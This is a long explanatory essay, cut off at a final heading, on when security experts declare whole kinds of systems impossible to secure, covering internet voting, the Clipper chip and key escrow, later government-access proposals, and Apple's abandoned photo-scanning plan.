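# When Security Experts Say a Kind of System Cannot Be Secured: Key Escrow, Copy Protection, Internet Voting and AI Agents

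## What it means to call a kind of system impossible to secure

Computer security is the work of keeping computers and the information on them under the control of the people entitled to use them. Most findings in the field concern one product. For example, a researcher discovers that a voting app lets an outsider change ballots, and the maker repairs or withdraws the app. Sometimes, though, experts judge a whole kind of system, including versions that nobody has written yet. A category verdict is a judgement that no system of a given kind can meet the security it needs. Since the 1990s, experts have reached category verdicts on key escrow (keeping a copy of a decryption key with a third party so that authorities can obtain it), copy protection for music and films, and internet voting. Running strangers' programs inside a web browser seemed likely to get the same verdict but turned out differently.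 The newest candidate is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model reads material such as email and then chooses actions.

Calling a kind of system impossible to secure requires an argument that covers every possible design, whereas one demonstration can establish a flaw in a product. Such arguments are older than the personal computer. In the late 1960s a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation studied computers that many people used at once from separate terminals. In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force told the US Department of Defense that the technology of the day could protect classified information in a "closed" environment, where every user had a clearance and sat at a guarded console on a protected line, but not in an "open" one, with uncleared users, unguarded consoles and unprotected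 lines. The task force also thought that a single system could alternate between the two environments, so its verdict depended on who could reach the machine rather than on the machine itself.

### Threat models, untrusted content and class breaks

A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what must be protected. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for engineers who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) write that a threat model serves both to identify the threats a designer worries about and to put other threats explicitly out of scope. Some threats always have to be out of scope, because an attacker with enough dedication and resources can defeat nearly any system.

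In the usual threat model for the internet, as Rescorla and Korver describe it, the attacker has almost complete control of the network but not of the computers at either end. The attacker can read, delete, alter or forge any message on the way, so a message that appears to come from a trusted machine may come from anybody. Untrusted content is text or other material that a system must process even though an attacker may have written it. Emails from strangers and nearly all web pages are untrusted content.

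A class break is an attack that, once it succeeds, works against every copy or user of a system. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) gives the example of an operating system flaw that lets an attacker take remote control of every computer running that system. By contrast, a burglar who picks the lock on one house must start again at the next.

### Four strengths of verdict

"It can't be secured" may mean any of four things:

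1. No known method works. The National Academies' *Securing the Vote*, a 2018 report from the US scientific academies, took this position on marked ballots returned over the internet. No current technology, it found, can guarantee their secrecy, security and verifiability.
2. No foreseeable method will work. This adds a forecast about research. In Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), 21 computer scientists wrote that no "known or foreseeable technology" can make internet voting secure.
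3. It is impossible in principle. No invention can help, because the requirements contradict one another or a mathematical proof stands in the way.
4. It should not be deployed.

Experts on internet voting have made claims of different strengths. *Security Considerations for Remote Electronic Voting over the Internet*, from 2001, concluded only that the technology "does not yet exist". The 2026 statement is stronger, but its signatories still allow that someone may some day propose an internet voting system that survives scientific scrutiny, so they do not claim that such a system is impossible in principle. Also in 2026, Verified Voting, a US nonprofit, used the mildest wording when it opposed a Maryland bill, saying that "at present" no known technology can secure ballots returned online.

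"No known method", "no foreseeable method" and "impossible in principle" are claims about what engineers can do. A person could accept any of them and still want the system built. To conclude that nobody should deploy it, one must also judge how much harm is tolerable, what the benefits are worth and how bad the alternative is, and technical knowledge does not settle those value judgements. *Evaluating e-voting (2016)* makes such a judgement explicitly. It credits internet voting with making elections much more accessible, but judges that the benefits of electronic voting do not outweigh the risks to a key part of the democratic process. Ware's task force also separated the technical claim from the value judgement. One numbered conclusion stated what technology could not do in an open environment, and another called it unwise to put sensitive information in a system in such an environment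 "unless a significant risk of accidental disclosure can be accepted".

Experts often leave the value judgement unstated. According to MeriTalk's *NASEM Is Latest to Urge Paper Ballots for Election Security*, the National Academies advised against returning ballots online "until and unless" very robust guarantees exist, because no known technology provides them. The advice follows only if an election needs a guarantee of that kind, and paper does not provide a perfect one either, as the 2026 signatories concede. They argue that internet voting is riskier because a single attacker anywhere in the world could alter a very large number of ballots at once, which is much harder to do with paper.

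### Five grounds

Some of the reasons experts give for calling a kind of system impossible to secure apply to more than one kind. One is that the attacker already holds the machine or the secret. Rescorla and Korver call protection "extraordinarily difficult" once someone has compromised a computer at either end of a connection. Jefferson (2014), in *If I Can Shop and Bank Online, Why Can't I Vote Online?*, explains why using the example of Zeus, a family of malicious software that infected home computers. Zeus waited until the owner connected to a bank, copied the password as the owner typed it, and could falsify the statement on the screen to hide the theft for a while. Encrypting the connection to the bank didn't help, because Zeus was inside the computer and copied the password before it was encrypted. Copy protection faces a worse version of this problem, because the customer it must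 restrain owns the player.

Another ground for calling a system impossible to secure is that two of its requirements conflict. *Going from Bad to Worse* (Park, Specter and colleagues, 2020) lists five minimal requirements for an election. Ballots must be secret. No undetected software error may cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Voters must be able to check their own ballots before casting them. Anyone who detects an error must be able to convince others of it. Finally, someone must carry out the audits that the system permits. Park and colleagues found no known technology that comes close to letting an internet voting system meet all five. Secrecy causes much of the difficulty. Voters need evidence that their votes were recorded correctly, but evidence good enough to convince an official might also satisfy a vote buyer. The best designs known to the 2026 signatories let voters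 check only ballots that they then discard, not the ones they cast.

Experts also argue from class breaks, in which one failure affects everyone who uses the system. Park and colleagues point out that a remote programmer who changes a line of code could in principle alter millions of electronic ballots in milliseconds, whereas altering millions of paper ballots requires physical access and handling them one by one. The argument holds even if attacks are rare, as long as one can succeed.

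Some operations may be too complex to run safely. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) made this argument against key escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. In a passage reproduced by W3C, the web standards body, they called the secure infrastructure it would require "beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Organisations learn, so a verdict based on their current incompetence can stop being true, unlike one based on a contradiction.

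The last reason for calling a kind of system impossible to secure is a mathematical proof that it can't be secured. A result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will do something harmful. People still use virus scanners because one that catches most harmful programs is useful, even though the theorem rules out a perfect one.

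Theorems about security also depend on their premises. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that a formal proof must begin from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Proofs that a system works have the same weakness, and *The HACMS program* gives an example. The developers of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), had proved its core correct. When John Regehr, a programming language researcher, stress-tested C compilers, he found bugs in CompCert too, in a part the proof did not cover and in the hardware model it assumed. The proof was still valuable within its assumptions, since after about six years of processor time he found no errors in the proved part that produced wrong code.

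These grounds support verdicts of different strengths. Only a theorem or a true contradiction between requirements can show that something is impossible in principle. Complexity and a compromised machine usually support only "no known method" or "no foreseeable method". The prospect of a class break matters mostly to the decision about whether to deploy a system, because it affects how much damage a failure would do.

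### Why online banking survives fraud and a secret ballot does not

Jefferson argues that online banking is not safe either, though people commonly defend internet voting by saying they bank online without trouble. Banks, card companies and merchants lose billions of dollars a year to online fraud, but customers rarely notice because the businesses absorb the losses and pass them on in prices, fees and interest rates. No business regards one fraudulent transaction in a thousand as a vital concern, and many routinely cope with loss rates more than ten times higher. But one fraudulent vote in a thousand could change the result of an election. Jefferson notes that within about a decade, a US senator, a governor and a president all won by much smaller margins than that.

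Banks can tolerate fraud because people can detect and reverse it. Epstein writes in *Internet Voting* that customers are protected because a false payment shows up on their statement, the bank is liable, and the bank can reverse the transaction since both sides know whose account it came from. Jefferson adds that both sides of every major transaction keep their own records, so discrepancies eventually come to light.

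A secret ballot removes both protections on purpose. Officials know who voted and hold the ballots, but they must not know which ballot belongs to whom. Voters may tell anyone how they voted, but they must not be able to prove it, because then they could sell their votes or an employer could demand the proof. If officials learn after polling day that an attacker altered one person's ballot, they cannot find it and remove it from the count, because the system destroyed the link between voter and ballot. Park and colleagues also observe that no one can insure an election or compensate the voters afterwards.

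The laptop, browser, encrypted connection and malicious software may be identical in the two cases. The verdict differs because the requirement differs. A legislature that publishes how each member voted could hold those votes online with far less risk, since any member whose vote was recorded wrongly would see the error and object. Internet voting could also keep the secret ballot and give up some convenience. Jefferson says that most of the security problems, though not the privacy ones, would go away if voters also mailed in signed paper copies of their ballots for officials to audit. Most advocates of internet voting oppose this, because a voter who has to mail a paper copy might as well have voted by mail.

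### What experience can and cannot show

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, showed that waiting to see what happens can settle such disputes only if the system fails, which shows that it is insecure. However long a system goes without failing, no one can show by observation that it is secure, because it may still fail later.

Herley argues that no observation can refute a claim that some property is necessary for security. To refute it, an opponent would have to produce something that lacks the property but will still keep an asset safe. Nobody can show that a thing will do so, because failure proves it insecure but no amount of uneventful use proves it secure. Herley says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe.

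A category verdict such as "All internet voting systems are insecure" has this form, since it claims that a system can be secure only if it is not an internet voting system. If a country votes online for twenty years and nobody finds any tampering, a critic can say that the attack has not come yet, or that it came and nobody noticed. By contrast, one successful attack refutes the builders' claim that their design is sufficient for security. Herley considers it a weakness of the critic's claim that, if it is wrong, no later event will reveal the error. The verdict may still be true, but its support has to come from the argument behind it, because the passage of time can add little.

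Herley also describes ways to make such claims testable. A prediction with a time limit can be proved wrong. So can a claim that states the conditions under which a difference should appear, provided those conditions are not elastic. His example of an elastic condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker." People can also check whether a design meets a stated list of goals, although meeting them does not prove it safe. The claim that no design can satisfy five listed requirements is therefore testable, because a single design that satisfied them would prove it wrong.

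If nobody can observe security, the history of a category verdict has to rest on things that people can observe. Three questions cover most of it:

1. Was the system broken, in a laboratory or by real attackers?
2. Was it built and put to serious use? If nobody built it, a clean record means nothing.
3. Did its builders lower the requirement? A voting system that works only for recorded votes, or a bank that survives by refunding its customers, has not refuted a verdict about the stricter goal.

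The answers still need care because the well-known cases are not a fair sample. People retell warnings that came true or started a long political fight, but they tend to forget warnings about systems that went on to work without much trouble, and nobody keeps a register of those. Some verdicts also stopped the system from being built, which leaves no evidence for or against them. Even if every famous verdict that a kind of system cannot be secured had proved correct, that would not show how often experts are right about this.

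## Key escrow in the 1990s: the Clipper chip and the 1997 report

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. When two people make an encrypted phone call, their devices usually agree on a new key, called the session key, for that call. Anyone tapping the line hears only noise. If the encryption method is sound, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another, and each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of keys to try.

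In the early 1990s, US officials feared that cheap encryption would make court-ordered wiretaps useless, because it protects a drug dealer's calls as well as a bank's. As a remedy, they proposed key escrow, in which a third party would hold a spare copy of each user's key. Users would get strong encryption, but their privacy would also depend on that third party.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES, the standard encryption method of the time. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried about criminals using the device and persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a new system from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. In return the government promised to buy a large number of the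 new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original devices.

The new system ran on a microchip called Clipper, which the government announced on April 16, 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme that would protect business secrets and private calls without shielding "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals". It stressed that the chip gave the police no new powers, since a wiretap would still need legal authorization, normally a court order.

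Clipper used a secret cipher called Skipjack. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, so an eavesdropper would have about 17 million times as many keys to try. Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today* that the NSA kept the cipher secret because anyone who knew it could build a version without the escrow. Manufacturers could use Skipjack only by buying tamper-resistant chips. Smid managed the escrow programme, and Denning was one of the outside experts whom the government invited to examine Skipjack. These experts found no significant risk that it had a hidden weakness or that any known method could break it, but other cryptographers could not check their findings.

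Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent "unit key". The factory split the unit key into two halves and gave one to each of two government agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Neither half revealed anything about the key, because each on its own was just a random number. For example, suppose the key is 1011. The factory picks a random number, say 0110, as the first half. For the second half it writes 1 wherever the key and the first half differ and 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101. Comparing the two halves in the same way restores 1011.

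At the start of a call, each chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field", encrypted with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. The field contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits) computed from the other data so that the receiving chip could detect tampering. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid field.

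Denning and Smid describe how a wiretap would work:

1. With legal authorization, police tap the line and record the encrypted call along with its access field.
2. A special computer at the monitoring site decrypts the access field with the family key and displays the chip's serial number. The session key is still locked under the unit key.
3. Police send the serial number to both escrow agencies and certify that the wiretap is lawful. A government attorney must confirm this.
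4. Officers of each agency take their half of the unit key from a double-locked safe and carry it to the monitoring site on a floppy disk.
5. The computer combines the halves, uses the resulting unit key to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call. One unit key opens both sides of the conversation, because both chips use the same session key.
6. When the authorization ends, police erase the unit key and send both agencies a confirmation.

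Under these rules, no single person could obtain a key, and nobody needed to see one. Denning and Smid wrote that the safeguards were meant to make the risk of unauthorized access negligible, but they did not assess how well the safeguards would work. The interim system depended on people carrying disks by hand, but its planned successor would send the key halves electronically so that police could decrypt calls within two hours of presenting their papers.

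### Blaze's attack

The government adopted the design as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. By then the NSA had lent Blaze prototype cards that plugged into a computer and used the same escrow system for email and files. He wanted to know what would stop someone from using Skipjack while withholding the access field.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field really contained the session key. It could check only whether the field's 16-bit checksum was valid. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could therefore have the card test random strings until one passed, and send that string instead of the real field. The other person's chip would work normally, but police who decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and key.

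Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured 38 milliseconds per test, so finding a string that passed would take about 42 minutes on average. With 60 cards working at once, it would take less than 45 seconds. He built a file-encryption program that used this method and otherwise worked just like the approved version, but he conceded that the delay was too long for phone calls. Two people who both wanted to evade the escrow had an easier way. The receiver's chip could generate and load its own valid field, so the sender did not need to transmit one.

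After a draft leaked, The New York Times (1994) reported the finding on its front page. Officials replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature with enough time and effort, and had accepted this. They argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would buy a device without escrow. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's telephone device gave users no way to test access fields, and that production cards could pause or lock up after too many invalid ones.

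Blaze had considered such repairs. Locking the card would let a saboteur disable it by sending noise. A 32-bit checksum would work better, because the same search on the same card would take about five years, but the 128-bit field had no spare room. The designers would have to either enlarge the field, which meant re-engineering many components, or leave out part of the session key. If they left out part of the key, police would have to find it by trial, which Blaze thought would take a few seconds.

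Blaze's attack refuted the claim that Clipper's design would guarantee police access. It did not let strangers listen to anyone's calls, and Blaze pointed out that users who evaded the escrow were, if anything, safer. The attack also did not show that every escrow system must fail. Frankel and Yung attacked Clipper and several rival designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, but they also suggested ways to build better ones. Companies offered their own escrow systems, some of which ran in software and let private firms hold the keys.

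### The government's case and the 1996 study

Officials said they had three choices: do nothing and lose wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave everyone exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrow. They admitted that criminals who took enough care would always find encryption without escrow. They wanted to keep unbreakable encryption from becoming so common that careless criminals used it too.

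The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) was the fullest independent review. Its committee had 16 members, 13 of whom had access to classified information. One was a retired deputy director of the NSA, according to Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996). The committee found the argument about careless criminals plausible, because many would use whatever was at hand. It also pointed out that whether escrow helps or harms privacy depends on what it is compared with. Most phone calls in 1996 were unencrypted, and an eavesdropper could listen with a pair of clips in an apartment basement, so a Clipper phone would be more private than an ordinary one. But it would be less private than the same phone without escrow. Escrow could also protect people from illegal police wiretaps, since an officer would need keys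 from two agencies and would leave a record.

Even so, the National Research Council committee advised against "aggressive" promotion of escrow "at this time". Nobody had run it on a large scale, and there was no evidence that it would solve the most serious problems the police faced. It might also hold back new services, and nobody knew how the market would respond. The committee recommended that the government try escrow on its own communications first. It also said that no law should ban any form of encryption inside the United States, and that the government should gradually relax, but not abolish, its export controls on encryption. The committee thought widespread private encryption was inevitable, so it urged more research into other ways for police and intelligence agencies to gather information.

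The committee was making a judgement about timing and evidence, and it left open the possibility that escrow would work. It observed that procedural risks tend to become real problems in the long run, but thought only experience could show how large they were.

### The 1997 report

A year later Abelson and ten other cryptographers and security experts went further. The group included Blaze and Peter Neumann, who had served on the 1996 committee. By then officials were talking of "key recovery" and were willing to let private companies hold the keys. The group examined what the government required of all designs, regardless of their differences. Police had to be able to decrypt both calls and stored files without the user knowing, and to get a key within two hours, day or night. The system also had to cover most of the encryption in use around the world.

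"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) argued that any key escrow system built for government access creates a new way to reach the unencrypted data. The user cannot control this access and is not supposed to know when someone uses it, so the person with the most reason to notice a mistaken or fraudulent request is left out. A business that keeps spare keys for its own files avoids this problem because it can tell its staff when it uses one.

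The people who run the system could also abuse it for money, out of conviction or under blackmail. A government might use its access to help its own country's companies. The stored keys would also attract outside attackers, since someone who stole a recovery company's master key might be able to read all its customers' messages. Splitting keys reduces this danger but costs more, and police still need a system that quickly reassembles them, which an attacker could target instead.

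Key recovery also destroys forward secrecy, the property that stealing a key today does not expose yesterday's conversations. Two phones can achieve forward secrecy by creating a new key for each call and erasing that key afterwards. Nobody can then decrypt a recording of the call, not even the people who made it. If police must be able to decrypt the call later, someone has to keep a key that can decrypt it, and a thief can steal that key. Clipper had this weakness. Its designers intended police to be able to use a unit key to decrypt calls recorded before they obtained the key, and the 1996 committee noted that anyone else who got the key could decrypt old recordings too.

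Much of the report concerned the scale of key recovery. Abelson and colleagues counted over 800 encryption products worldwide and more than 17,000 police agencies in the United States that might request keys. They expected about 100 million internet users by 2000 and, under universal key recovery, hundreds of billions of recoverable session keys. For each request, a recovery centre would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, identify the right user and data, find the key, deliver it securely and keep a record, all within two hours. The experts thought such a system would inevitably release the wrong key or accept a forged request at times. They doubted that it could work securely and economically even with a one-day deadline. An attacker might also steal an officer's digital signature key and use it to request other people's keys.

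Lastly, key escrow would require round-the-clock trusted staff, government inspection and redesigned products, and nobody had shown who would pay for them. Businesses might want a spare key for stored files, but almost nobody needs to recover the key to a phone call, because callers who lose it can set up a new one.

None of these arguments proves mathematically that secure key escrow is impossible. It is almost a matter of logic that an escrowed system is less secure than the same system without escrow, because adding a second way in cannot make it more secure, but it may still be secure enough. Escrow does contradict forward secrecy, because nobody can both destroy a key and keep it for the police, but many useful systems do without forward secrecy. The rest of the argument was about people, organisations and the state of engineering. Abelson and colleagues accepted that a particular escrow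 system might be fairly secure at great cost, and that someone might even prove a simple design secure under certain assumptions. They judged the full infrastructure to be beyond the field's competence, which amounts to claiming that no known method works at that scale, and they said only that its risks "may" prove unacceptable.

The 1997 report cited the failures in Clipper as a sign that escrow systems would probably contain flaws that let outsiders read users' data. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because the flaw Blaze found harmed only the wiretapper. The flaw did show that even the NSA could make a mistake when adding escrow to a cipher.

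The 1996 committee and the 1997 report agreed that nobody had run anything like this before. The committee thought a government trial could help to fill that gap in knowledge, while the 1997 report treated the lack of experience as a reason to expect failure. The government might have learned a good deal about its own procedures from a trial, but a trial could hardly have tested a worldwide system with thousands of recovery companies and many governments making requests.

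### How the policy ended

Clipper sold poorly. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 secure telephone devices, including models without the chip. The model that contained only Clipper went mainly to government customers. The White House had told the Attorney General to pay for Clipper devices from a fund of confiscated assets.

The government's main leverage was export law, which classed encryption as a weapon. American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a licence to sell it abroad. In 1995 officials offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys instead of 40-bit ones if the keys were "properly escrowed". Blaze recalls that the government had given up by the end of the decade. It relaxed the export rules so that companies could sell strong encryption in mass-market products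 without a special licence, and from about 2000 encryption spread into more and more software.

Clipper had already failed in the market before the 1997 report came out, so the report cannot explain its failure. Blaze thinks his paper may have sped up that failure. But he thinks Clipper would probably have failed anyway, because the growing store of keys would have been a tempting target and the chip made customers pay for something that software could do almost for free. Exporters had their own reasons to resist. The 1996 committee warned that the export rules hurt American companies abroad and helped foreign competitors.

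Civil-liberties groups had opposed the plan from the first day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that the administration seemed to have decided a key point before hearing from the public (EFF, 1993). When the government later asked for comments on the standard, nearly all were hostile. The 1996 committee thought that officials' secrecy in developing Clipper had tainted escrow in general and made calm discussion difficult. Distrust mattered more because the scheme was voluntary, so people could refuse to buy the chip.

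The experts' technical judgment may have mattered more to the later key recovery plans. *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, a page on the internet history website Living Internet, says the experts "helped slow the government push", but this is weak evidence. The same page attributes the 1999 break-up of an industry alliance for key recovery to pressure from civil rights groups. Commercial and civil liberties objections seem to have mattered most, although the technical and commercial problems overlapped. Clipper was expensive because it needed special hardware to prevent users from removing the escrow, as they could have done with software.

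Nobody built the worldwide system that the 1997 report warned about, so its security was never tested. The government had also forecast that encryption would cripple wiretaps, but Blaze reports that investigators met encryption in six of the 3,194 legal wiretaps in the official figures for 2010, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often get the unencrypted data or the keys from a computer instead. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) quotes a former NSA chief as saying in 2015 that "we mastered the problem we created by the lack of the Clipper Chip", partly through the bulk collection of data. The wiretap figures predate the spread of encrypted messaging on smartphones, which revived the demand for government access.

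## Government access to encrypted data since 2015

Smartphones made strong encryption common. In 2014 Apple and Google announced that new phones would encrypt their contents by default, with keys that neither company held. Messaging services were also adopting end-to-end encryption, in which only the phones in a conversation hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them. WhatsApp finished switching its billion users to end-to-end encryption in 2016, after which a court order to the company could not produce the text of a message.

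James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then British prime minister, both called for government access to encrypted communications, but neither published a design for it. Comey said in 2014 that the FBI wanted to use "the front door", with court orders and clear legal rules. After the murders at the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, Cameron said that Britain must not allow a means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant.

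### "Keys Under Doormats"

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had signed the 1997 report against key escrow, replied in July 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They asked whether anyone could build exceptional access at an acceptable risk. Exceptional access means any built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. They had no official proposal to examine, so they worked through two cases, a worldwide messaging app and a locked phone, and found three general problems.

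One objection was that access would undo recent improvements in security. In the most commonly suggested escrow design, the sender's app encrypts each message with a fresh key, then encrypts that key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent. Police who intercept the message ask the agent to decrypt the key. The agent's private key can therefore open every message sent this way. The 1997 report had already objected that escrow rules out forward secrecy, but this mattered more by 2015 because companies were rapidly adopting forward secrecy. Many systems also use a single key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone who obtains the key to read a suspect's messages could also forge them.

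Another problem was complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test the new feature, and testing would be harder because police would use it in secret. The experts had a recent example of how long a deliberate weakness can last. US export rules in the 1990s had forced companies to ship weak encryption abroad. Websites kept supporting it for customers with old software, and it was still causing vulnerabilities in 2015.

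Finally, the experts repeated the 1997 warning that a store of keys would attract attackers and would be hard to protect because of the demand for quick access. A recent break-in at the US Office of Personnel Management showed how far the damage could spread. Attackers stole personnel records, and many federal agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on that one office.

The experts thought that jurisdiction might be an even greater obstacle. If people in China use a British company's messaging app, must the company give the Chinese police access? If every phone sold in America carries an FBI key, what happens when a foreign visitor brings a phone without the key? The experts listed about two dozen questions for anyone drafting a law. Could users add their own encryption? How would the design permit secret surveillance of a few suspects but prevent it from being used on everyone?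 Could outside experts review the design? Who would be liable "when (not if)" a critical key leaked?

The experts called the proposals "unworkable in practice" and said that legislators should reject them "absent a concrete technical proposal" and adequate answers to the experts' questions. But they described the requirements of access as only "nearly contradictory", and they invited governments to publish specifications for experts to analyse. In effect, they claimed that no known method works and advised against deploying one. There is some tension between calling a demand unworkable and complaining that it is too vague to assess, which the experts resolved by putting the burden of proof on the governments that wanted access.

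Abelson and colleagues' argument was also stronger for messages than for phones. An app can discard the key to a message once the recipient has read it, but a phone has to keep the key to its owner's photographs. They acknowledged that many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, but doubted that the practice would scale worldwide. Several later designs therefore dealt only with phones that police had seized.

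### Designs offered in reply

In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, publicised a proposal for giving police access to locked phones. Each phone would encrypt its own passcode with a public key belonging to the manufacturer and store the result. Police with a warrant would put the seized phone into a special mode, read the encrypted passcode from its screen and send it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would decrypt it with a private key kept in a vault and send the passcode back. Once police unlocked the phone, a chip would permanently freeze its contents so that nobody could alter the evidence or return the phone to its owner without revealing the search.

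Ozzie argued that manufacturers already guard equally dangerous secrets, the keys they use to sign software updates. Cryptographers replied that a company signs updates fairly rarely and with few people involved, but would have to use the unlocking key for thousands of requests from many police forces. Signing keys also leak, and Abelson and colleagues had pointed out that the makers of the Stuxnet and Duqu 2 malware used keys issued to legitimate companies. The cryptographer Eran Tromer also found a flaw in the procedure. A criminal who has stolen a phone could copy its encrypted passcode onto a fake phone and let police seize the fake. When police typed in the passcode from the manufacturer, the fake would transmit it to the criminal, who could then open the stolen phone.

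In a 2018 paper, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a design for government access meant to avoid a master key. Each phone would store its passcode in a component that could be read only through a physical connection. Whoever wanted the passcode would also have to keep control of the phone for a set time, for example 72 hours, and obtain an authorisation from the manufacturer that worked for that phone alone. The delay makes secret or large-scale use difficult. An owner would notice a phone missing for three days, and an attacker without physical access to the phone could not use the mechanism at all.

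Savage's design addresses the fear of mass surveillance better than Ozzie's, but it depends on tamper-resistant hardware. Manufacturers often can't fix security flaws in hardware they have already sold. The manufacturer would also still have to keep the authorisation secrets for hundreds of millions of phones and check who was requesting them. A government that can hold a traveller's phone for three days would easily meet the design's requirement for physical access.

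Neither design helps with live conversations. For these, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested in a 2018 essay that a messaging company could add a police officer to a conversation as an extra participant and stop the app from announcing it. This is possible because, in most messaging apps, the company's servers determine whose keys each phone encrypts a message for. The messages would remain end-to-end encrypted, but the police would be among the recipients. Levy and Robinson compared this to the clips that police once attached to telephone lines.

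Opponents called it the "ghost" proposal. In 2019 a group of 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected that it would leave the encryption intact but break authentication, the user's assurance of who is in the conversation. Every copy of the app would have to be able to hide a participant, and an intruder or corrupt employee who took control of the company's servers could exploit that. WhatsApp and Apple have since introduced systems that let phones check automatically that the company is not handing out false keys. To add a hidden participant, a company would have to weaken these checks.

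Other researchers tried to use the cryptography itself to limit police access. In 2018 Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed encryption that a government could break only at great expense. They estimated an initial cost of $100 million to several billion dollars, followed by $1,000 to $1 million for each message. No third party would keep any keys. The price would stop ordinary criminals and make mass surveillance unaffordable, but a wealthy foreign government could also pay it, and it would fall as computing got cheaper.

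Matthew Green, who had helped to write "Keys Under Doormats", and his colleagues Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer published a more ambitious design in 2021. Police would have to record each warrant on a public ledger, which would show how many warrants existed but conceal their targets. The police key would work only if the ledger held a matching entry. The researchers could build this with fairly standard tools for messages sent after a warrant took effect. But police who seize a phone or obtain a backup usually want older messages, and for those the design needed witness encryption. This lets someone decrypt data only if they can prove a given statement, such as "a valid warrant for this person is on the ledger". No practical version existed at the time, and the researchers gave reasons to think that any design with the same guarantees would need something about as powerful.

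The objections about vaults, fake phones, hardware and false keys are technical, and a better design might meet some of them. The political objections would remain even if the engineering were perfect. A manufacturer that unlocks phones for the FBI will receive the same request from governments that jail journalists, and may have to obey or leave the country. A ledger can record that a judge signed a warrant, but not whether the judge was independent. The objection that criminals would switch to another app is partly about behaviour. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls that the GCHQ officials thought criminals would not switch, and that they expected the details of any access scheme to become public anyway.

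### Scanning on the phone

With client-side scanning, the phone checks files for illegal material before encrypting them, so nobody needs a spare key. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for photographs that users were about to upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photograph and compare it with fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. The fingerprint would stay the same if someone resized or slightly edited the picture. The cryptography would keep the result of each comparison secret from both the phone and Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple could then decrypt copies of the matching pictures, and an employee would check them before the company made a report. To prevent any one government from adding other pictures, Apple would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations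 in different countries.

Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and made two different images with the same fingerprint. This showed that people could study the program and search for ways to fool it. It did not defeat the whole system, because Apple had also planned a second, secret comparison on its servers and a human check.

In October 2021 fourteen experts, many of whom had also written "Keys Under Doormats", published "Bugs in Our Pockets". They argued that anyone who has the scanning program can look for ways to evade it or to plant innocent-looking pictures that trigger it. Their main objection was to searching the devices of people who are not suspected of any crime. According to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), they regarded this as bulk interception spread across every device.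 Users cannot tell from a list of fingerprints what their phones are looking for, and a government could demand additions to it. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but the experts pointed out that the promise was only company policy and that the technology would work equally well for political images.

Levy and Robinson disagreed, arguing in 2022 that designers could reduce these risks enough to make such systems acceptable for protecting children. This dispute is less one-sided than the one over escrow, because scanning does not conflict with forward secrecy and a match against known images reveals little about the rest of a user's photographs. The accuracy of scanning is a technical matter, but whether the list of material it searches for stays limited depends mostly on laws and institutions.

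Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The day the decision to drop it became public, Apple also announced Advanced Data Protection, an option that extended end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data, including photographs and backups. By 2023 the company had come to accept its critics' main argument, and an Apple executive said that scanning users' private iCloud data would give thieves new openings to exploit and could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

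### The record of telephone wiretap systems

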